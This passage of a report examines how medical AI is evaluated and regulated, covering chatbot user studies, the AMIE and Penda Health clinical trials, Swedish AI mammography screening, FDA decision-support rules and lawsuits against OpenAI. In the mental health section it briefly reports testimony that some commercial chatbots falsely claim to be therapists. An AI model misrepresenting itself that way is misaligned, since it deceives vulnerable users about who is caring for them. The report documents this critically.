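| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
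| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who did not use the assigned models chose the right course of action about as often as those who did, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost at several points in the conversations. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out some of the information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition at some point in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of cases, but many people did not include it in their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 possible conditions on average, only 34% of them correct, and people were not very good at picking the correct ones. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

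Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. Models that scored above 80% on matching exam questions sometimes had users who scored below 20%. Simulated patients' success at identifying conditions in a scenario was unrelated to real people's success. A developer who tests a health chatbot only with simulated patients may therefore see the best results in the scenarios where real people do worst.

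Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. All three models they tested are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants also had to imagine their symptoms, whereas someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or panic. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well today's chatbots perform, but the reason for testing chatbots with real users still holds.

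### Silent trials

*The silent trial* reports how a model failed when its developers moved from old data to live patients. The model predicts which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, have an obstruction. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in earlier testing to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The team found changes in the infants' ages, the balance of left and right kidneys, and the image format. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two separate silent-trial datasets. The failure harmed no one because nobody treating the infants had seen the predictions.

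A model can also need adjustment after a much larger test at several sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's mammography system in the NHS. On 115,973 archived mammograms from five screening services, the system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read them. Both figures are low, probably because they count cancers that appeared during 39 months of follow-up. The team then ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without affecting anyone's care. The live data differed enough from the archive that the team had to recalibrate the threshold for a positive result.

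The X-ray laboratory could copy the NHS evaluation in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, which ran a chest X-ray system in "shadow mode" (a silent trial) and reviewed its outputs afterwards. Hiding the outputs removed the risk that they would delay a patient's care or that radiologists would defer to a wrong answer. But a silent trial cannot measure how often radiologists would defer to the system, because they never see its outputs.

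Before anyone sees the output, a team should also try to make the model fail. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* suggests testing it on images distorted by metal implants and on unusual anatomy. For a chest X-ray classifier, the equivalent would be images that show a pacemaker or cut off part of a lung.

### AMIE's first real patients

In early live use, a system has to work with a clinic's staff, equipment and internet connection. In Thailand, nurses used Google's AI to screen photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 that the system had rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, often because of bad lighting, and that slow connections held up the queue. Patients whose photographs were rejected could be told to visit a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes were healthy. The system, now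 under Google's sister company Verily, has since been tested further. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists a prospective study in live care and tests in four countries for it, but only retrospective studies for several competing products.

Google has been more careful with its conversational system AMIE. In earlier studies, actors playing patients typed messages to either AMIE or a primary care doctor. AMIE performed as well as the doctors, and better in some respects, but doctors don't normally see patients through text chat.

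*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026) describes AMIE's first use with real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston teaching hospital's clinic. AMIE took their history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician received the transcript and a summary.

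The study had several safeguards:

- Clinic staff had already decided that the patients did not need emergency care, and the team excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints.
- One of seven specialist physicians from the hospital watched each conversation live through a shared screen.
- The supervisor had to stop the chat if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, serious distress, potential clinical harm or a request from the patient to stop.
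- Afterwards, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.
- After ten patients, the team stopped recruiting until it had reviewed all the data.

Supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations, though they spoke up three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The absence of stops is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The patients also knew that someone was watching, which may have affected how they used the system.

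For the 98 patients who went on to their appointments, the researchers checked AMIE's suggested diagnoses against the diagnosis in the medical record eight weeks later. The correct diagnosis, or something very close to it, was at the top of AMIE's list in 56% of cases, in the top three in 75% and on the list in 90%. Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's lists and treatment plans about as highly overall as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient, read the medical record and see AMIE's transcript.

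Some problems could hardly have arisen in a study with actors. Two people gave one reason for their appointment but turned out to want to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health problem, so they had to leave the study. Clinicians had no chance to read the transcript in 27% of the cases for which they completed a survey. Halfway through, the team switched AMIE to a smaller, faster model because the research servers had become too slow, so the results combine two versions of the system. Real patients also rated AMIE's trustworthiness lower than actors had.

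Brodeur and colleagues present AMIE as a research system and call their study an initial one. They ask for larger comparative trials and say that autonomous use would need further safety studies. They are withholding the code and prompts, partly because these depend on Google's internal infrastructure and, "more importantly", because of the risks of unmonitored medical use. This restriction is weaker than it sounds, because AMIE runs on ordinary Gemini models with no special medical training, and Google has already published its main techniques. Brodeur and colleagues also write that the study "establishes" that AMIE's conversations with patients are safe and feasible. That claim is too strong for a study of 100 supervised conversations with patients whom staff had already screened for emergencies.

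### Language-model advice in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model on far more patients. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship, provide most of its care. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit, but the officer makes every decision. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red alert means the officer must read a warning before continuing.

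*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to an AI decision support tool. For the others, the tool ran in shadow mode, which recorded alerts without showing them. Physicians then checked the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. In the group with AI, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

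Live use exposed problems that testing had missed. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its answers arrived too late, and Penda had to rewrite the code. Some clinicians typed their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many serious problems uncorrected as those without it. Penda responded with coaching, local champions and scores comparing each clinician with colleagues, and the tool's effect grew. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and Penda's management campaign.

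The reviewers also judged only written notes, and notes may improve without the patient getting better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A separate trial began four days after that study ended. The global health organisation PATH (2025) had announced that it would test whether the tool could reduce missed diagnoses and spare patients repeat visits. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

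Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and one clinic had 329 patients with AI and 24 without. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

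The notes did improve again, with reviewers more likely to rate the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the record itself as good when the officer had used AI. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* leads with this result and states in the next line that there was no significant difference for patients.

Several factors may explain why better notes did not lead to measurably better health. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so there were few failures to prevent. Penda's standards were already fairly high. The officers also often disregarded good advice. An expert panel judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, but the officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The trial offered them no extra incentive to use the tool.

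The panel rated 42 of the 1,000 alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Independent reviewers did not link any of the trial's 27 hospital admissions or six deaths to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Michigan Public (2026) reports on Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi who credits the tool with catching a child's heart problem that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. This is compatible with the trial's result, because a tool can help a few patients a great deal without changing the average enough for a trial of this size to detect. But anecdotes tend to leave out patients harmed by bad advice, so measuring the net effect requires a comparison group.

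### Mammography screening in Sweden

The best example of medical AI going from a good test result to benefit for patients is a Swedish trial in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI in the trial gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to screening with the usual two readers. They then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last one.

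| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it did. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, adds that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. That could justify using AI even if it detected no more cancers, because radiologists are scarce.

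Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. It rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if the number missed stays the same. Using the rates in the table, about two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity would remain if both groups had had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers may never have harmed the women. The expert panel thinks most of the benefit is genuine, because most of these cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Fewer interval cancers would be stronger evidence of benefit, and fewer deaths stronger still, but the trial did not establish either.

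The trial also shows why screening needs very high specificity. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an early analysis of about 80,000 women. Radiologists using AI called back 22 of every 1,000 women for more tests, of whom about six had cancer and about 16 did not. With a specificity of 90%, they would have called back around 100 healthy women per 1,000.

The Swedish system was a commercial product, not a research prototype, and its makers have since released newer versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7, which the Swedish trial used, with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both versions. In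 the Swedish trial, mammograms with the highest score went to two radiologists, so an update could change which women get a second reader. The newer version seems better, but the trial's results may not apply exactly to it. Hospitals therefore have to keep checking results after release, even with a product that did well in a trial.

### Whether trials delay help for people without a doctor

Trials take time, and patients may suffer while they wait. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu and colleagues. AI Consult costs about four cents per patient. The people who design the trials mostly have their own doctors, but if such a tool helps, every year of testing means deaths among other patients that it could have prevented.

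New models also come out faster than trial results. The Kenyan trial used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and its results appeared a year later, when much better models were available. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. At the trial's pace, recruiting that many would have taken over two years, so requiring such a trial for every new model would amount to a ban.

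The objection is weaker than it looks because it assumes the tool helps. The Kenyan trial found no clear benefit to patients from a tool that had greatly improved clinicians' notes. In the study by Bean and colleagues, people who used a language model were no better at deciding what to do than those who relied on a search engine or their own knowledge. Agweyu and colleagues also report that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. These patients needed better care, so another source of advice will help only if the advice is good and someone acts on it.

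Simpler tools may also help. Before it had any language model, Penda added basic decision trees to its record system. Within a year, and alongside other improvements, its clinicians' adherence to treatment guidelines rose from 40%, the national level, to over 90%. There was no comparison group, so the decision trees may not account for the whole increase, but a clinic with little money could reasonably start with them.

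Testing need not delay access much. A network that cannot train all its staff at once can randomly choose which staff get the tool first, as Penda did in its earlier study. That study used routine records and the clinics' general consent form, and collected usable data from nearly 40,000 visits in 11 weeks. At that rate, a trial could reach 100,000 visits in about six and a half months. Researchers would still need a reliable way to learn about admissions and deaths, since only 39% of patients answered Penda's follow-up calls.

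The case for early release is strongest where a trained health worker can reject bad advice and the clinic records what happens next. It is much weaker for a chatbot that advises patients who have nobody else to ask. These patients may have the most to gain, but they are also the least able to recover from a mistake. The Kenyan studies provide little evidence about them because every patient in those studies saw a clinician. AMIE's safeguards would not work for them either, because there would be no doctor to watch each conversation. A developer could start with community health workers who use the chatbot on patients' behalf and can refer urgent cases. It could also compare districts that get the chatbot first with those that get it later.

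## How medical AI reaches patients without device review

The X-ray laboratory's classifier needs marketing authorisation before hospitals can use it routinely, however well it does in tests. Anyone can ask a general chatbot about a cough, although it has no such authorisation. Hundreds of millions of people turn to ChatGPT for health advice each week, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* In a survey that the health policy organisation KFF published in March 2026, 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. But a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI.

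Products avoid device review in several ways. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. Makers of general-purpose and wellness products claim no medical purpose. Hospitals build tools for their own patients, and some companies operate under government pilots.

### Decision support for clinicians

The exemption for clinical decision support comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that qualifies is not a device at all, so its maker doesn't need marketing authorisation. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, the agency explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

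1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an IVD, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on the software.

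The first criterion excludes both the X-ray classifier and the slide classifier, regardless of how accurate they are or whether a radiologist checks every result. Even an ordinary photograph counts as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose.

Small changes to a product can affect whether the FDA enforces device requirements for it. The examples in this table come from the guidance. Some of the software in the middle column may technically be a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for it.

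| Subject | No device review | Device under FDA oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | Suggests a diagnosis from the radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Heart disease | Estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | Estimates the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Blood sugar | Suggests next steps from laboratory results | Checks readings from a continuous monitor every 30 minutes for dangerous lows |
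| Back pain | Recommends a care pathway for chronic pain | Recommends a care pathway after an acute injury |

The distinction between images and text reflects the type of input more than the danger to the patient. A tool that reads typed notes and recommends the wrong antibiotic could do more harm than an X-ray classifier whose answer a radiologist sees only after writing a report. The rule is easy to apply, though, since a developer nearly always knows whether its software analyses images.

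The FDA interprets "recommendations" in the third criterion as options for a clinician to consider, so software that gives a single specific diagnosis or instruction does not meet it. In January 2026, the agency added an allowance for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. It does not intend to enforce device law against software that gives a single recommendation in those cases, as long as the software meets all the other requirements.

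Under the fourth criterion, a clinician needs enough time and information to disagree with the software. The FDA considers this unlikely in an emergency, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. An alarm for sepsis is therefore a device function, even if it uses only information from the patient's record.

To meet the fourth criterion, developers must do more than tell clinicians to use their own judgement. The FDA recommends that they state the software's purpose, users and patients, identify its inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated it. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data for the patient. In one of the agency's examples, a developer trained a tool on 100,000 cases from ten sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA treats the tool as a device because clinicians cannot tell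 which inputs it used, whether the validation cases were independent, or which variables led to a recommendation. An exempt product should therefore come with far more information than the X-ray laboratory's four-word disclaimer.

A language model could in principle qualify. The guidance includes software that gives doctors a list of possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. But a company that builds such a tool on someone else's foundation model may not know what was in the training data. The model can also write a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. A doctor can still judge the recommendation by checking the explanation against a clinical guideline. That may be enough, since the FDA accepts other ways of enabling independent review.

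Developers decide for themselves whether their software meets the criteria, and no regulator has to confirm this before they start selling it. The US health secretary can remove the exemption from a software function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but only after notice and a comment period.

Advice aimed at patients does not qualify, because the third criterion covers only recommendations to professionals. The FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, and its examples include an app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose. The distinction makes sense if professionals are better at rejecting bad advice than the laypeople in the British chatbot experiment were. But the FDA's statement, read literally, would cover much of what people ask chatbots to do.

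### ChatGPT, America.gov and wellness products

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026. In July it rolled out Health in ChatGPT, which CBS News describes as a dedicated space for sharing medical records. OpenAI's January announcement said the feature was meant to support medical care, not replace it, and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, although users share the same records a doctor would consult to make a diagnosis.

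According to MedTech Dive, commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview. This describes current practice and is not a ruling on any product's legal status. The decision support exemption cannot explain this practice, because it does not cover software for patients. Intended use is a better explanation, since the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can say that the product is for writing, programming and many other tasks. The FDA also has policies of not enforcing device law against some lower-risk software for patients.

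This treatment of general-purpose products has a reasonable basis, since if every product that could answer a medical question were a device, search engines and encyclopaedias would need authorisation too. But the argument is weaker for a product's health section, particularly one that works with a person's own records. The FDA could argue from the design of such a product that it is a device, as it did with WHOOP.

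Ramaswamy and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested the January version of ChatGPT Health on 60 scenarios written by clinicians. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of the emergency cases it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The study did not involve real patients, and OpenAI has released newer models since. The result is still a reason to test the current version the same way, because a disclaimer about diagnosis does not help someone with an emergency who has been told to wait a day.

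The US government launched a chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". This is closer to a guarantee than a disclaimer. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder asked it 37 questions on subjects including autism and vaccines, and found that it got some things right and others wrong. The health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

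A chatbot restricted to official sources can be only as accurate as those sources. In November 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its page on autism and vaccines to say that studies had not ruled out a link, contrary to the scientific consensus. A chatbot could repeat that claim while still using only official sources, as promised.

Gounder reports that on the day of the launch, Kennedy said AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He was speaking about AI in general. If a chatbot company made the same claim about its product, the FDA, which is part of Kennedy's department, could cite it as evidence of a medical purpose.

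Other companies design their products to stay outside device review. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), the FDA does not typically regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing. It also tends not to regulate general wellness products. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personalised wellness recommendations, and said that this required no premarket submission. The feature would not have qualified for the decision support exemption, because it analyses a continuous signal and advises the wearer directly.

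Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, describes most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She says companies are concentrating on administrative tools and on following up established guidelines until the FDA clarifies what it wants, because nobody wants to be the test case.

Mental health is a particular worry. A company that markets an app for treating depression faces questions from the FDA that the maker of a general companion chatbot can avoid, even if the two products have the same conversations with users. A study in *JMIR Mental Health* found that nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee in 2025 that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

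### Tools that hospitals build for themselves

Much of device law fits awkwardly when a hospital writes software for its own use, because the hospital is not selling it. In the United States, FDA regulations exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. These practitioners also do not have to file a 510(k), because that duty applies only to those who must register. The exemption clearly covers a doctor who writes a small program for her own patients, but it is less clear whether it covers a hospital system with thousands of staff. Even where the exemption applies, a sepsis alarm built in-house performs the same device function as a commercial one.

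Laboratories have a stronger argument for avoiding device review when they develop their own tests. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that would have regulated these tests as devices, and the agency formally withdrew the rule that September. The court treated laboratory testing as a professional service. A hospital laboratory that builds its own slide classifier might rely on that reasoning, but the case was not about AI software, and a court could decide that the program is a device even if the test is not.

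The safety of these tools depends heavily on the hospital. Kellie Owens, an ethicist at NYU Grossman School of Medicine, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres scrutinise their AI tools closely, but it is often unclear who is responsible for making sure a tool keeps working well. A small hospital that copies a tool from a large one may have nobody to do that work. A hospital that built its own tool also has no vendor to turn to for help.

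The EU has an explicit exemption for in-house devices, in Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation. A health institution can make and use a device without a CE mark if it meets these conditions, among others:

- The device meets the relevant general safety and performance requirements of the regulation.
- The institution does not transfer it to another legal entity.
- The institution makes and uses it under an appropriate quality management system.
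- The institution justifies in its documentation why no equivalent device on the market can meet the needs of its patients at the appropriate level of performance.
- It publishes a declaration identifying the device and any requirements that the device does not fully meet, with reasons.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

The exemption does not cover manufacture on an industrial scale. National authorities can ask for the justification and inspect the institution's work.

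Suppose a university hospital in Germany wants to use the X-ray classifier on its own patients. If the hospital developed the classifier, it could try to use Article 5(5). If a university that is a separate legal entity developed it, handing over the finished software would cause a problem. The hospital would also have to explain why none of the CE-marked products for chest X-rays is good enough, which would be hard for a classifier that finds common conditions but much easier for a model for a rare childhood lung disease.

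The exemption is much stricter than a disclaimer, because the hospital takes on a manufacturer's duties in return for skipping the outside assessment. But patients may learn little from the public declaration, because the detailed performance data belong in documentation that the hospital keeps for the authority. A patient who wants to know how often the classifier misses a collapsed lung may have to ask.

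### Utah's prescription renewals and the FDA's TEMPO pilot

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The plan covered about 190 common medicines and excluded injections and drugs for pain or ADHD. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the software could renew routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

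Utah allowed autonomous prescription renewal through an AI programme that lets the state relax its own rules for a company under agreed conditions. The state can relax rules on matters such as who may prescribe, but federal law defines what counts as a medical device. The decision support exemption fits autonomous renewal poorly because no health care professional reviews the recommendation before it takes effect. The company could argue that the system practises medicine under state supervision, but the FDA need not accept that a state's permission settles whether the system is a device under federal law.

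The safety case depends on what the system checks. Many renewals are routine, and patients who run out of blood pressure medicine while waiting for an appointment can come to harm. But a renewal is also a chance to notice a new side effect, a pregnancy or an interaction with another drug. A doctor's review of the first 250 cases may reveal common errors, but if a dangerous mistake occurs once in 1,000 renewals, there is about a 78% chance that none of those cases will contain it. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the review ends.

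The FDA has its own pilot, Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). Participating companies are exempt from the requirement for premarket authorisation while they collect data from real-world use. According to MedTech Dive, one participant is Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Patients in TEMPO also use products that have not completed a normal review, but the FDA knows which companies are taking part and what they are supposed to measure. It does not have this information when a clinic quietly adopts a prototype from a public repository.

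### The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI

Without prior device review, disputes about medical advice from AI reach the courts after someone has allegedly been harmed. CBS News reports that a man has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him bad medical advice. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press reported that the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints allege, among other things, that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policy for the whole industry. The plaintiffs have yet to prove their claims.

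OpenAI's terms tell users not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. Its usage policies prohibit using the service to provide tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. The company can cite these statements to argue that it disclosed its product's limits and that relying on an answer alone was unreasonable. How much this helps depends on the type of legal claim.

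A case about misleading consumers depends on the overall impression the company gave. A disclaimer counts in the company's favour, but a general caution in the terms may not correct a specific message that the product is safe. Any limits that OpenAI's terms place on users' own claims are unlikely to bind the attorneys general, who are enforcing state law and never agreed to those terms.

An injured person who claims that the company failed to warn properly must usually show that a better warning would have prevented the harm. The experiments on warnings complicate both sides' arguments, because they suggest that a generic caution does little to protect people, but also that a stronger one might not have changed what the plaintiff did.

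A design defect claim avoids that difficulty. The plaintiff argues that OpenAI could reasonably have made the product safer, for instance by having it always direct people with certain symptoms to emergency care or refuse to recommend a dose. In many US states, a warning does not excuse a maker for leaving in a danger that a reasonable design would have removed. OpenAI would then need to defend its testing and safeguards as well as rely on the disclaimer. But the plaintiff may first have to persuade the court that a chatbot's answers are a product, and then that the advice caused the injury.

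### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not change policy. The agency left open whether acting on its ideas would require new legal powers.

The main proposal is a way of judging risk on two axes. One is the severity of the consequences if someone relies on a wrong output. The other is how independently the software acts, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists its four levels:

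- **Non-directive:** the software informs without telling anyone what to do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
- **Action-directing:** it tells someone what to do, such as directing a patient to seek emergency care.
- **Action-taking with supervision:** it acts while a health care professional oversees it.
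- **Fully autonomous:** it acts alone, as Utah's renewal system would after the initial reviews.

Risk rises along both axes. A chatbot that explains what cholesterol is would be near the bottom of the scale, and one that tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner would be much higher.

A disclaimer would not return the second chatbot to a lower level. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA acknowledges in its framework paper that adding "talk to your doctor" to an output that directs action does not make it less directive. The Chamber, a business federation that might have been expected to object, agrees.

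The scheme applies only to devices, but the FDA did not explain which generative AI functions are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold issue critical to many developers. The agency said only that "some or all" of the functions now used in health care may fall outside the focus of its device oversight. A chatbot that gives risky advice could therefore rank high on both axes and still face no review, because nobody has decided that the scheme applies to it. Covington adds that the FDA's discussion paper does not explain how the two axes relate to the three existing device classes or how much evidence each risk level would require.

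For products that are devices, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" evaluation, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. Developers would first run the finished product on standard tests of knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour. They would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, such as with archived patient data, actors playing patients, a silent trial or a prospective study. Tests can only sample a language model's possible inputs and outputs, because there are too many to check one by one. But good exam results did not predict how well members of the public did with a chatbot's help, so the second stage matters more for products aimed at patients.

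The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, an adviser to device companies, says the agency has suggested this trade before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. Monitoring detects a problem only after it has reached patients, and only works if someone can trace a bad outcome back to the software.

Many medical products rely on a foundation model from another company, which may change the model without the device maker's knowledge. The paper suggests that foundation model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the FDA. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its own application without seeing the trade secrets in it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to the files that a maker of gel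 capsules can submit for use in drug applications.

According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective. A model developer has more commercial reason to file if it wants device makers as customers than if it mainly sells a general chatbot. A chatbot seller may prefer to avoid involvement with a device regulator, as Google does in its terms for MedGemma. A voluntary file would also not show how the chatbot performs when patients use it directly.

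### Responses from doctors, hospitals and business

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Nearly all the commenters favour regulation in proportion to risk, but they disagree about who should bear the burden and where device law should start to apply.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, according to an AMA press release. Its requests on mental health chatbots are more specific. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA urges lawmakers to implement stronger safeguards for AI chatbots* reports that the AMA asked lawmakers to clarify when AI tools count as medical devices, require continuing safety monitoring and reports of harm, and penalise systems that present themselves as licensed clinicians. Clarifying device status would address the question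 that the FDA left out of its paper.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the groups believe the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive for faults in the model, since a doctor cannot inspect its training data or stop an unannounced update. But doctors and hospitals have an obvious interest in avoiding liability, and some failures depend on local conditions that a vendor cannot easily know about, such as a portable X-ray machine that produces unusual images or staff who have stopped checking the tool's drafts.

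The American Hospital Association responded to an earlier FDA request about AI devices already in use. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the association asked the agency to focus monitoring on higher-risk devices, fit new requirements into existing rules, and address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, foundation model developers and health systems, supports the two axes as a way of thinking about risk. It wants the FDA to decide first whether each function is a device under the statute, including whether the decision support exemption applies. It objects to the axes becoming a new de facto classification system. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, since two manufacturers might otherwise place similar products at different levels.

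The Chamber is concerned that sharp boundaries between regulatory categories encourage companies to design products to avoid a category rather than to reduce risk. The decision support exemption already creates this incentive, because a developer can avoid review by building software that reads the radiologist's report instead of the image. Increasing requirements gradually would reduce this problem among devices, but there would still be a sharp boundary between devices and everything else.

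The Chamber also wants the FDA to count the harm of sending people to a doctor unnecessarily, as well as the harm of failing to send them. This is fair, since chatbots often recommend a professional for minor complaints. Its request that the FDA not treat products for patients as automatically riskier is harder to accept without qualification. The Chamber is right that a tool that collects questions for a future appointment is much safer than one that changes a dose today. But a patient using the second tool may have no clinician to catch an error, and a clinician's review is often the most important safeguard.

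Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, would go further than the Chamber. He told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. That would cover products that now avoid device review because they are marketed as general-purpose, but it would require a test other than intended use, and probably a new law.

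Reuter (2026) reported in November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that the FDA plans to develop a policy on generative AI in medical devices. The policy may take years. According to Covington, the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance later.

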